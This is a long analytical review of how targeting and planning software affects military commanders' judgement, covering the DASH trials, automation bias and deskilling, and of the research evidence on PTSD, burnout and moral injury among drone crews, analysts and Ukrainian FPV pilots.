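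Long watches, overload and a night without sleep went with less agreement, less use or less trust, while difficult questions went with more reliance, so these findings don't support a general rule that stress makes people follow machines. This may be because people under strain do whatever takes the least effort. They may approve a target if that takes a single click, but ignore the software if using it means opening another window. The sonar experiment tested sleep loss in trained military personnel, but none of these experiments put people in fear for their lives while they worked with an aid.

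### Options that never reach the commander

In all these examples, the officer still has something to check. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is more worried about what the officer never sees. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In a triage trap, the software has already dropped the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

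Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. Software was monitoring a hotel's security cameras for a particular person, who left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software worked as designed, but it gave that camera's footage a low priority and ranked stronger matches from other cameras higher. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that the person had left.

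In targeting, software could just as easily omit an alternative to attacking. Suppose it ranks options by the chance of destroying a group of vehicles in the next ten minutes. Waiting until the vehicles leave town scores zero, so it never appears. The commander is shown three possible strikes, each with different munitions, and carefully chooses the least harmful. A study of automation bias would find no error in that choice. Neither training nor scepticism about the recommendations would restore the option of waiting unless the commander thought of it unprompted.

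The line between hidden and underweighted options is less sharp than Talbert makes it. The hotel footage still existed, and an analyst could find it once they had a reason to look. An option on the fourth page of a list is technically visible, but hardly anyone with two minutes will reach it. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes a wider influence, in which software affects which options seem credible and how much time people have left to judge them.

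Commanders have also never seen every option. Their staffs choose which targets and plans to present, and they get tired, have favourite ideas and guess what the commander wants to hear. Facts can also go missing before they reach the staff. Marijan notes that later reporting attributed a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran, which killed at least 157 people, to outdated intelligence rather than AI.

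Software filtering is worse than filtering by a human staff only if it removes more of the important options or if its omissions are harder to notice. Talbert's argument is stronger on the second point. A commander can ask a staff officer what else the team considered. The same model may also miss the same options in every headquarters that uses it, and an enemy who learns what it misses can exploit that repeatedly. Researchers could test the first point by having independent experts list the reasonable options in a set of past cases, then counting how many reach a commander with and without the software. Talbert and Marijan offer arguments and examples but no such count.

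### What the DASH trials compared

The main evidence that software can give a commander more options comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. Companies build planning tools, and military personnel work on the same simulated problems. The tools produce courses of action, which are plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

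| 2025 trial | Software | People without it | Quality of the plans, according to the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Planning about seven times faster | Not given | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | "On par" in the press release, but a general said that not all the software's plans would work |
| DASH 3 | A plan in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

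The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software in DASH 2 was as accurate as people, and that adjusting a single algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), was more cautious. He said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A planner can miss an error like that much more easily than an obviously impossible order.

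The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's official article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It calls plans "viable and tactically valid" but doesn't define either term or explain who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. A valid plan might be one that the aircraft have enough fuel to fly, one that an experienced officer would endorse, or one that is also lawful and keeps harm to civilians acceptable. The article's only clue to the standard used is that the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces.

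The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The kind of mistake Claude described in DASH 2 may therefore have had little chance to show up in DASH 3.

The comparison also favoured the software. The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human plans as a whole. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds details from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme. The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The data was an unclassified approximation of what they normally used, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the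 best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could use them.

DASH 3 shows that a well-prepared tool can beat overloaded human memory on new material in one hour. Overloaded memory is a realistic weakness of human planners, and it may matter a lot in a large war. DASH 3 doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced staff on a familiar problem. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

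Even the reported speeds are hard to reconcile. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying the tools were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. Cutting 90% from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, but Henley reports in the same article that the tools took less than one. The numbers may describe different tools or problems.

The published DASH results compare software with people working alone. A trial that measured how often people notice an invalid plan from the software would be more useful for assessing human oversight. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and if 97% were valid, nine would be. A person reading all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, other software would have to pick out a few for the commander,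 so a tool that generates more options can still leave the commander with a narrow choice.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of automation argue that it frees people to think. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said after the latest trial that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected workload data but gives no figures.

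In Wohleber's experiment, students with the more reliable software rated their workload at 32 out of 100, compared with 40 for the others, and made better decisions. This supports using more reliable software over less reliable software, but the experiment had no group working without automation. If the software searches and sorts well, an officer may have more attention left for judging whether the attack is justified.

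A commander can spend the time that software saves on more scrutiny or more targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who took part in a follow-up experiment in May 2026. His team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and with the tool it completed five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. If the software replaced only clerical work, the team lost nothing, but if some of the saved time had previously gone into questioning the information, the team gave up some scrutiny for output. The captain's remark doesn't show which happened, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when he made it.

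### Does judgement decay without practice?

According to the deskilling argument, people need practice to maintain their judgement, and automation takes that practice away, so their judgement has decayed by the time the machine fails and they need it. Deskilling usually refers to the loss of practical abilities, such as reading a radar picture or planning a route by hand. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea to moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to recognise and respond well to what matters morally in a situation.

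Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the idea of moral deskilling to commanders in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating and acting, much as they become brave by doing brave things. If so, repeatedly deferring to software trains an officer to defer. They argue that this harms the officer even if every recommendation is correct. They don't want commanders to reject the software, and they write that routinely ignoring a useful tool may show a lack of prudence.

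Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure any decline in judgement. The premise that judgement needs practice is plausible but incomplete, because people improve most reliably when they find out whether they were right. An officer who rejects a target may never learn who was in the building. Twenty years of such decisions could strengthen a bad habit as easily as a good one, so the judgement that automation threatens may be less sound than they assume.

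Whether automation removes practice depends on what the officer still does. The captain's team handled five or six tasks instead of one, which could mean more practice in judging plans, or more in clicking "approve" and less in building a plan from nothing. The Patriot crews show that a skill can also be missing from the start, because the Army had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

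The premise that judgement decays with lost practice needs the most evidence, but researchers often support it with studies that measured something else. Endsley and Kiris found that people decided more slowly after an automation failure, but those people had lost track of the current situation. They could recover by catching up, whereas a lost skill takes retraining. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites a Wharton study in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers call this cognitive surrender, but it describes how people behave while using the tool and isn't evidence that they have become worse at the task without it.

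A direct test of deskilling would have officers judge cases without software, use it for a year, and then judge similar cases without it. A comparison group would work by hand throughout. To test moral judgement, researchers would also need to agree on what counts as judging well. None of the work discussed here on commanders or targeting staff made such a comparison, so moral deskilling among them remains a conjecture.

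The last step is that judgement fails just when the machine does, partly because software is most likely to fail when an enemy jams it or behaves in a new way, and officers have the least experience of those cases. In an invented example, software works in 900 of 1,000 cases and is right in 95% of them, and officers decide the other 100 alone. Practised officers who catch 60% of the software's errors and are wrong in 20% of the cases they handle alone would make 38 wrong decisions in all. Deskilled officers who catch 30% of the errors and are wrong 40% of the time on their own would make about 72. Practised officers with no software would make 200.

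On these assumptions, deskilling nearly doubles the mistakes, yet the force still does far better with the software than without it. That advantage shrinks if the outages last longer or come when mistakes do the most harm. The example leaves out good recommendations that officers reject.

Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of AI sharp or monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official thought the pace of deployment might explain this. New officers will be particularly hard to assess. An officer who has used planning software since training may never acquire the judgement that older colleagues could lose. Tests before and after a year of use would not reveal this, because the officer's unaided scores would be low both times.

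## Stress among crews who kill from a distance

Fatigue makes drone crews less accurate, but long shifts may not be the hardest part of the job. Reaper pilots and sensor operators also kill people, sometimes after watching them for weeks, and then drive home to their families. Medical researchers have found a lot of exhaustion and distress among these crews, but little support for the frequent claim in news reports that this work causes as much post-traumatic stress disorder as fighting on the ground.

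### PTSD, burnout and moral injury

*Psychological Effects on UAV Operators and Proposed Mitigation Strategies to Combat PTSD* (Campbell, 2021) lists the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A person meets them if, for at least a month after a traumatic event, they keep reliving it, avoid reminders of it, think or feel more negatively, and are easily startled, irritable or unable to sleep. Clinicians diagnose PTSD by interview, but many researchers instead use the PTSD Checklist, a questionnaire with scores from 17 to 85.

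Burnout is exhaustion caused by work, usually with cynicism about the job and a feeling of no longer doing it well. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational problem, not a medical condition. Researchers often measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that covers all three features.

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs. It isn't a diagnosis. *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, an article from the advocacy group Special Operations Association of America, explains that the American diagnostic manual now gives it a "Z-code". These codes cover matters such as homelessness that may need a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. Questionnaires for moral injury exist, but *Eye in the sky* (Wallace and Costello, 2017) cites a review that found moral injury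 hard to separate from PTSD and depression.

Suppose a sensor operator watches a man for three weeks and then guides a missile onto him. A boy runs into view seconds before it hits, and dies. If two months later she still relives his death, avoids reminders of it, hardly sleeps and jumps at every noise, she may have PTSD. If she is tormented by the belief that she should have steered the missile away, she has a moral injury. If months of rotating night shifts have left her exhausted and indifferent to the work, she has burnout, which she could have developed without ever firing. She may well have all three, but a better roster would relieve only the burnout.

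Sources disagree on whether watching a death on a screen can count as the traumatic event that a PTSD diagnosis requires. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that drone operators often don't qualify because nobody threatens them. SOAA points out that the current diagnostic manual also accepts indirect exposure to disturbing details, usually at work. A sensor operator's job involves such exposure, so physical safety alone shouldn't rule out a diagnosis, although some doctors may still think it does.

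### Why the work might cause harm

Drone crews can watch the same person for days or weeks before a strike. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator quoted by SOAA, would see a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats. The same man would then walk to another compound, build a bomb and deliver it. An operator may grow attached to the person he is watching and still believe the strike is justified.

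The camera also shows what the missile does. *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, a set of lecture slides by Sanderlin, reports that 88% of operators had seen live, uncensored video of targets dying. But for Yackley, the aftermath of strikes was less traumatic than seeing what people on the ground did to each other. If others feel the same, the camera may also harm crew members who never fire.

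Drones fly around the clock, so crews work rotating shifts that can exceed 12 hours, according to Sanderlin. Yackley describes a "seat lock", in which an experienced operator who has just finished a shift of eight to 12 hours must stay until told otherwise.

Crews also switch between war and home every day. Wallace and Costello summarise a 2013 article by Hernando Ortega, who called this being "deployed in place". A pilot might finish a combat sortie over the Middle East and be driving home to their family an hour later. Troops who go overseas together tend to form close units, which helps protect them from combat stress. Ortega argued that drone crews miss out on this.

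Secrecy makes it harder for crews to talk about their work with a partner or an ordinary doctor, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The US Air Force placed psychologists with high-level security clearances in drone units, partly to make it easier for crews to get care. Yackley has a simpler complaint, that he has spent 25 minutes of a 30-minute appointment explaining what a drone is.

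The last proposed cause is responsibility without personal danger. Xue and colleagues draw on Rachel MacNair's idea of perpetration-induced traumatic stress, which comes from harming others rather than being threatened. An infantryman who returns fire can tell himself he had to. A Reaper crew can sometimes say it was protecting troops on the ground, but never that it was protecting itself. A rival theory is that distance makes killing feel like a video game and so reduces its emotional impact. Both could be true, because a safe operator may feel less fear but more guilt.

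The US Air Force study *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) compared some of these causes among 715 members of drone crews who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. According to a summary in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the odds of meeting the symptom criteria for PTSD were higher among people who worked 51 hours a week or more, those who had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, and those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. These results support the explanations based on long hours, witnessing deaths and responsibility, but they don't prove what caused the symptoms, because people who are already distressed may remember more deaths or blame themselves more.

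Burnout seems to depend less on killing than on working conditions. Wallace and Costello describe an early Air Force survey in which crews of unarmed surveillance drones were more often exhausted and cynical than crews of armed ones, and reported more stress from long hours, shift work, long commutes and stalled careers. In later surveys, the worst sources of stress were again understaffing, rotating shifts and extra administrative duties.

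### Drone pilots and conventional pilots

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published the most quoted comparison in a US military medical journal in 2013. According to Psychiatric News (2013), they used data on 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of conventional aircraft who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011. They counted 12 mental health outcomes in the pilots' medical records, including disorders such as depression and PTSD and problems that needed only counselling, such as trouble with a partner.

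Wallace and Costello report that 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6% of the conventional pilots had at least one of these outcomes. Time magazine reported that the drone pilots' rate was 60% higher. The rates differ more than the percentages, probably because the records covered fewer years of service for the average drone pilot. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, number of deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems, no significant difference remained. Before adjustment, both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole.

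The PTSD result is uncertain because only three drone pilots and 20 conventional pilots had the diagnosis. The rates were 0.9 and 0.7 new cases a year per 1,000 pilots, respectively. (Wallace and Costello give the rates per 1,000 persons, but three cases among 709 drone pilots would be more than four per 1,000, so these must be yearly rates.) The 95% confidence interval for drone pilots runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so their true rate could be less than half the figure for conventional pilots or nearly four times as high. The study is better evidence that the two groups have similar mental health overall than that they have the same risk of PTSD.

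### What crews report in surveys

Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine have run most of the surveys of American drone crews. In their anonymous 2010 survey, 5% of armed drone operators and 2% of non-combatant airmen had PTSD according to a checklist. The rates of general distress were 20% and 11%. Wallace and Costello think that the distress rate, more than the PTSD rate, worried commanders, who depended on these crews and couldn't easily replace them. The Air Force later put psychologists with security clearances in drone units.

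Rates were lower in a follow-up with data from 2010 to 2012. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) found high distress in about 11% of operators and probable PTSD in less than 2%. That is about the level of the non-combatant airmen in the earlier survey. The psychologists may have helped, but the two surveys may also have reached different mixes of people.

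Another survey in the same year gave a higher PTSD figure. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, reported that 4.3% of 1,084 operators had moderate to extreme symptoms that fitted the diagnostic criteria of the time. The moderate group included people with checklist scores of 37 to 49, below the recognised PTSD cut-off of 50. Wallace and Costello defend counting them because people with partial PTSD may be more likely to develop the full disorder later. That is a good reason for doctors to follow them up, but 4.3% is still not the share of operators who had PTSD.

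In the 2019 study of 715 crew members, 6.15% met the symptom criteria. This doesn't show that PTSD had become more common, because the study left out anyone who had not witnessed a traumatic event and used a newer edition of the diagnostic manual. If about 88% of crew members witness such events, as reported in Sanderlin's slides, and the rest have no PTSD, the rate among all crew members would be about 5.4%. With samples of this size, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

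### Clinical interviews and the Israeli study

*Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (Haynes et al.) found no current cases of PTSD caused by remote warfare among 85 US Air Force pilots and sensor operators, who were given both a checklist and a clinical interview. Unlike a checklist, an interview lets a clinician ask whether bad dreams come from a strike, a divorce or something else. But the sample is small. If 2% of all crew members had PTSD, a random sample of 85 would contain no cases about 18% of the time.

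The main Israeli study, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), is smaller still. The researchers gave 41 drone operators at one air force base questionnaires on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic symptoms. Some were still in training, and 78% said they had seen battlefield scenes. The researchers found no sign of clinical PTSD, although only about 30 people completed the questionnaires on traumatic symptoms. Nine operators (22%) had mild depression, and 11 (27%) scored above the cut-off for anxiety.

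Operators with more than three years in the job had an average depression score of 5.69, compared with 2.58 for newer ones. Both averages are in the normal range, which runs from 0 to 8 on a 63-point scale. The senior operators also reported more stress. But the team found four significant differences in about 50 comparisons between groups, and two or three would be expected by chance alone. They suggest the difference between senior and newer operators could reflect burnout building up over a career rather than exposure to combat. Only volunteers took part, and some may have feared that colleagues in such a small community would recognise their answers.

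Gal and colleagues also describe what appears to be the American interview study, and add that its most distressed participants did not name remote warfare as an important cause of their distress. This fits the surveys in which crews complained most about staffing and shifts.

### The Army study and the 8.2% figure

The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. It followed each soldier for about two and a half years on average. Some Army operators fly the Gray Eagle, which carries missiles, while others only watch and help direct attacks. Operators often belong to the units they support, so they may see people they know wounded or killed.

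Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the drone operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. The operators were younger and had higher aptitude scores, and more of them had never deployed to combat. After adjusting for these and other differences, the researchers found that operators were 34% less likely to receive a new diagnosis at any given time (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%). They also adjusted for earlier checklist scores, which is debatable because those scores measure the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. Doing so may have made the operators' advantage look smaller than it was.

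In their 2026 review, Xue and colleagues report that 8.2% of the operators in this study had PTSD within 24 months. That figure doesn't appear in the study, which found PTSD less than half as common among operators as among the other soldiers. A rate of 8.2% would make it more common among operators. The figure matches the share of Air Force drone pilots who had any mental health outcome in Otto and Webber's records, so the reviewers may have confused the two studies.

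The review also cites Nelson and colleagues as evidence that crews who carry out strikes suffer more burnout than crews who only watch. Their study didn't measure burnout or separate the two groups, and the early Air Force survey found the opposite.

### Where "nearly half" comes from

Another widely repeated figure is that 45.7% of drone operators have at least one psychological symptom. The Hospitalist's *Drone Warfare May Raise New Mental Health Concerns* reports it from a 2026 talk by Cécile Gorin, a French military psychiatrist, but doesn't name the study behind it. The symptoms included alcohol consumption, disturbed sleep and anxiety. In the same study, 2.9% of participants had PTSD.

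The number of participants isn't given either. The smallest group that could produce both percentages is 35 people, of whom 16 had at least one symptom and one had PTSD. The real sample may have been larger, but if it was 35, one more case would have doubled the PTSD rate.

Other sources give similar percentages for different measures. SOAA quotes a 2023 article in which 46% to 48% of drone operators had psychological consequences that affected their work or personal lives. Gal and colleagues cite an American survey of 900 operators in which 46% reported high stress. The figures for high stress, one bad symptom, and trouble at work or home are not rates of mental illness. People who sleep badly because they work nights could count towards all three. Judging what the job adds would also require knowing how many other shift workers in the same force have such symptoms.

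### Why the rates differ

| People studied | How researchers identified PTSD | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 709 US Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Medical records | 0.9 new cases per 1,000 a year | Conventional pilots, 0.7 |
| US Air Force armed drone operators, 2010 | Anonymous checklist | 5% | Non-combatant airmen, 2% |
| 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, published 2014 | Reported symptoms | 4.3% | – |
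| 715 US Air Force crew members who had witnessed trauma, published 2019 | Reported symptoms | 6.15% | – |
| 85 US Air Force pilots and sensor operators | Checklist and clinical interview | No current cases from remote warfare | – |
| 41 Israeli drone operators, 2014 | Questionnaires | No sign of clinical PTSD | – |
| 2,856 US Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | Medical records | 3.26% in about two and a half years | Other enlisted soldiers, 6.87% |

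Some of this variation comes from the difference between screening and diagnosis. Screening picks out people who need a closer look, so it also flags some who turn out to be well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 crew members have PTSD, and a checklist flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would flag 16 people correctly and about 29 wrongly. A survey based on the checklist would give a rate of 4.5%, more than double the true rate of 2%.

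Medical records, by contrast, undercount cases because they include only people who sought help or whom a doctor noticed. Aircrew have a strong reason to avoid seeking help, since a diagnosis or its treatment can stop them from flying. Yackley says that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on non-flying status. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times more likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder anonymously than in a screening that identified them.

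Concealment on that scale could explain much of the gap between records and surveys. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) contrasts the 4.3% of operators who reported PTSD symptoms with about 1% in medical records. Multiplying 1% by two to four gives 2% to 4%. The comparison is rough because the survey counted people with symptoms at one time, while the records counted new diagnoses.

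Fear of being grounded undermines some comparisons more than others. Conventional pilots have the same fear, so it would hide a real difference between them and drone pilots only if drone pilots concealed more of their symptoms. It is a bigger problem in the Army study, where most of the comparison soldiers had no flying job to lose. Nelson and colleagues accept that operators may have played down their symptoms to keep working. In their study, 6.2% of operators had taken the PTSD checklist, compared with 9.3% of other soldiers, which could mean that operators had fewer symptoms or that they hid them better.

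Whether a PTSD rate looks high or low also depends on the comparison group. A rate of 4% is twice the rate among the non-combatant airmen in the 2010 survey and close to the yearly rate of 3.5% that Wallace and Costello cite for American civilians. It is less than half the 8.3% they give for the Australian armed forces. Military recruits have passed medical checks, and pilots stricter ones, so even a rate equal to the civilian one may mean that the job has done some harm.

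"Drone operators" may mean pilots, sensor operators or both, and sometimes analysts. Kieffer and Stahlman's *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes* separates pilots from other crew in US Air Force records from October 2003 to June 2019. Drone pilots and pilots of conventional aircraft both had a lower risk of mental disorders than people in all other Air Force jobs. Non-pilot drone crew had about the same overall risk as the rest of the Air Force, but a higher risk of PTSD. Studies that cover only pilots will therefore miss the crew who seem to be worse affected, and studies that pool all crew will partly hide the difference.

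Comparing services can also mislead. The Army operators' 3.26% equals roughly 13 new cases per 1,000 a year, about 14 times the rate Otto and Webber found among Air Force drone pilots. But other enlisted soldiers had about 28 cases per 1,000 a year, so most of the gap probably reflects differences between enlisted soldiers and Air Force pilots rather than between two kinds of drone.

### Do drone crews suffer as much as combat troops?

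Otto and Webber's study seems to have helped spread this claim. Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* correctly reported that drone pilots had the same rate of mental health problems as pilots of conventional aircraft. In *Stress among UAV operators*, Matthews describes a 2013 New York Times report that compared drone pilots' PTSD rates with those of "more traditional, combatants", which a reader could easily take to mean infantry. Matthews found little scientific evidence that drone pilots were more or less prone to combat stress than ground troops or other pilots.

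Most of the evidence on PTSD published since then suggests lower rates among drone crews. Surveys mostly put their rate at 2% to 6%. Wallace and Costello cite rates of 4% to 17% for American veterans of the Iraq war and 3% to 6% for British ones, so the range for drone crews overlaps with the British range and the low end of the American one. Later research found that most of the difference between the American and British troops came from how much combat they had seen. Wallace and Costello conclude that drone operators have about the same risk as other military personnel who see little combat.

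Gorin's figures show a similar pattern, with PTSD at 5% to 10% among drone operators in the published research and at up to 35% among troops on the ground. The figure for ground troops is an upper limit and the one for drone operators is a range, so the difference is probably smaller than it sounds.

In the Army study, soldiers who had returned from a combat deployment six to 12 months earlier were 3.3 times as likely to receive a new PTSD diagnosis as soldiers who had never deployed. Working as a drone operator was associated with a lower risk than among other enlisted soldiers as a whole. That group included mechanics and clerks, so the study doesn't directly compare operators with infantry.

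Gal and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a study in which drone operators in the Afghan war had a greater risk of PTSD than soldiers from units that had fought directly. They give no rates or sample size, and the finding conflicts with the larger studies. Xue and colleagues also write that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. But they then compare their mistaken figure of 8.2% for drone operators with 10% to 18% for deployed troops, so even their own figures contradict the claim.

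Drone crews as a group probably have less PTSD than troops in heavy ground combat, but they may have as much as troops who deployed and saw little fighting. Crews who have watched many bystanders die could have more PTSD than average. None of this applies to FPV pilots, who usually work within reach of enemy fire.

Burnout and moral injury are harder to compare. The Air Force surveys compared drone crews with non-combatant airmen, so they can't show whether crews are more exhausted than infantry. Wallace and Costello searched for studies of moral injury in drone operators and found none. Someone who feels guilty about a death but has no nightmares would not appear in most of the statistics above, so the low PTSD rates are good evidence about fear and flashbacks but poor evidence about moral injury.

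### Analysts who watch but do not fire

Intelligence analysts watch the same live video as drone crews. They help identify people, describe what they are doing and count the dead, but they don't fly the aircraft or release the weapon. If killing were the main source of harm, analysts should suffer less than the crews they support.

Lillian Prince, Chappelle and colleagues surveyed Air Force analysts who directly supported combat operations. Wallace and Costello report that the 2015 study was anonymous and compared the analysts with people in the same units who didn't work in intelligence. The analysts had higher rates of psychological distress. PTSD symptoms were about equally rare in the two groups, at 2.5% for the analysts and 2% for the others.

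The analysts' PTSD rate is towards the low end of the range for drone operators. A gap of two or three points is weak evidence that releasing the weapon adds to the risk, because the surveys reached different people at different times. The analysts' higher distress is more informative, because the comparison was within the same units. Since the analysts fired nothing, the distress must come from something else in their work, which could be the video, the hours or the pressure to get an identification right.

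Analysts can also feel responsible for a death. An analyst who reports that a man is carrying a rifle may learn after the strike that the object was a farm tool. The pilot fired, but would not have done so without that report. In the 2019 study, a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death was associated with PTSD symptoms among drone crews, so people who contributed to a strike without firing may be at risk.

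### The study Congress ordered

Congress has now ordered a broader study. According to SOAA, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly US defence policy law, directs the Secretary of Defense to examine how remote operations affect mental health, including how far drone operators, sensor operators and intelligence support staff suffer from PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout, anxiety and other conditions. SOAA expects the study to also require the department to assess whether it supports these people adequately. The article reports no findings.

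SOAA backs the study partly by arguing that earlier research found greater mental health stressors among remote operators than among conventional aircrews. This is compatible with Otto and Webber's result, because people can work under more stress without developing more disorders. To explain that difference, a new study would need to measure both stress and diagnoses in the same people, and to report results for pilots, sensor operators and analysts separately.

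Crew members may hesitate to tell the department that they are unwell, because the department that runs the study also decides who flies. The answers would also be incomplete if the department asked only people who are still serving. Nelson and colleagues note that their two-year window could miss PTSD that appeared or came to a doctor's attention later. A survey of current crews would not include Yackley, who left the work more than ten years ago and says that on some days he still struggles to start ordinary tasks.

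## Stress in front-line drone warfare

Unlike Reaper crews on another continent, FPV pilots in Ukraine usually work within reach of Russian artillery and drones. They also often see the target until the moment of impact. Infantry and civilians near the front live under the threat of similar drones flown by the other side. Flying these drones and being threatened by them cause different kinds of strain, but many pilots experience both.

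### Pilots as targets

The BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them* describes how Nazar Bokhii, the commander of a small drone unit, lost both hands and his left eye. He was in a dugout about 5 km from the front line when his unit hit a Russian mortar position 22 km away. Pleased with the hit, he went outside without stopping to listen, and a Russian FPV drone loitering nearby flew at him and exploded.

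Russian forces have good reason to target drone crews, who direct artillery, warn the infantry and carry out attacks themselves. Moisieiev writes in *Before, There Was 'Shell Shock.'* that troops hunt for pilots by locating the signals that control their drones. Goggles add to the risk because pilots wearing them can't see their surroundings.

Fear of death is a cause of battle stress for FPV pilots but not for Reaper crews. If researchers found a high rate of PTSD among FPV pilots, it would be hard to tell how much came from that fear and how much from killing through a camera.

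### What former operators told researchers

*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026), a study for the Ukrainian support organisation Veteran Hub, covers 39 veterans who had flown drones in the combat area and had left the military within the past two years. The research team interviewed the 35 men and four women between March and June 2026. Thirty-two had flown strike missions, and 27 had fought in another role before they became operators. Some had flown FPV drones and others small quadcopters that drop munitions or only observe, but the researchers don't separate the results by type of drone.

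The team recruited participants through social media, partner organisations and Veteran Hub's clients. Everyone in the sample had enlisted voluntarily. The researchers left out veterans whose injuries prevented them from living independently, and for ethical reasons they avoided detailed questions about losses and traumatic events. These choices probably make the group look healthier than drone operators as a whole.

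Most of the veterans said that working through a screen didn't make the war feel less real, though the researchers had expected that it might. One explained that crews in a fairly comfortable basement shared a radio channel with the infantry and heard the screams and the news of deaths. Another felt as though he were inside the picture. A man who did experience the war as unreal said he would otherwise have lost his mind.

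Skorokhod and colleagues found no grounds to conclude that killing enemy soldiers had, by itself, done much harm to the operators' mental health. Some operators felt joy after a hit, while others came to see hits as routine work. The operators found it harder to watch Ukrainian soldiers in trouble and be unable to help. Those who guided assault groups often lived alongside the men they guided. Others had to fly drones low over bodies to identify dead comrades. Some of the seven operators who had never flown strike missions regretted that they couldn't attack. American intelligence analysts may have had a similar problem. They fired no weapons but were more distressed than other people in their units.

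The finding about killing is weaker than it looks. In the same interviews, veterans described feeling numb, finding it boring to kill and no longer seeing the enemy as human. The researchers interpret these reactions as ways of coping, but clinicians also look for numbness as a symptom in trauma patients. A veteran who reports no distress may therefore be well or may have stopped feeling much, and interviews that avoid the worst events are a poor way to tell which.

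Some of the veterans struggled with killing. One said that every dead Russian made him think the same could happen to Ukrainian troops. Others had found civilians near a target. Commanders generally prohibited strikes in these situations, and units usually decided together whether to strike, but some strikes went ahead. One participant justified this by saying a brigade's mission is to protect its infantry. The researchers see a risk of moral injury in these cases, though they didn't measure it.

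Shift work affected the operators' health during service and afterwards. Some crews flew for four hours and rested for four, and one veteran who had worked this way still slept during the day. Another slept three hours a day for a year after he came home. A third dreamed of explosions and crawled under a wardrobe. Almost all the veterans felt that poor sleep had made it harder to adapt, although their sleep improved with time. The researchers left out the problems of veterans diagnosed with PTSD, so the study can't show how common the disorder is.

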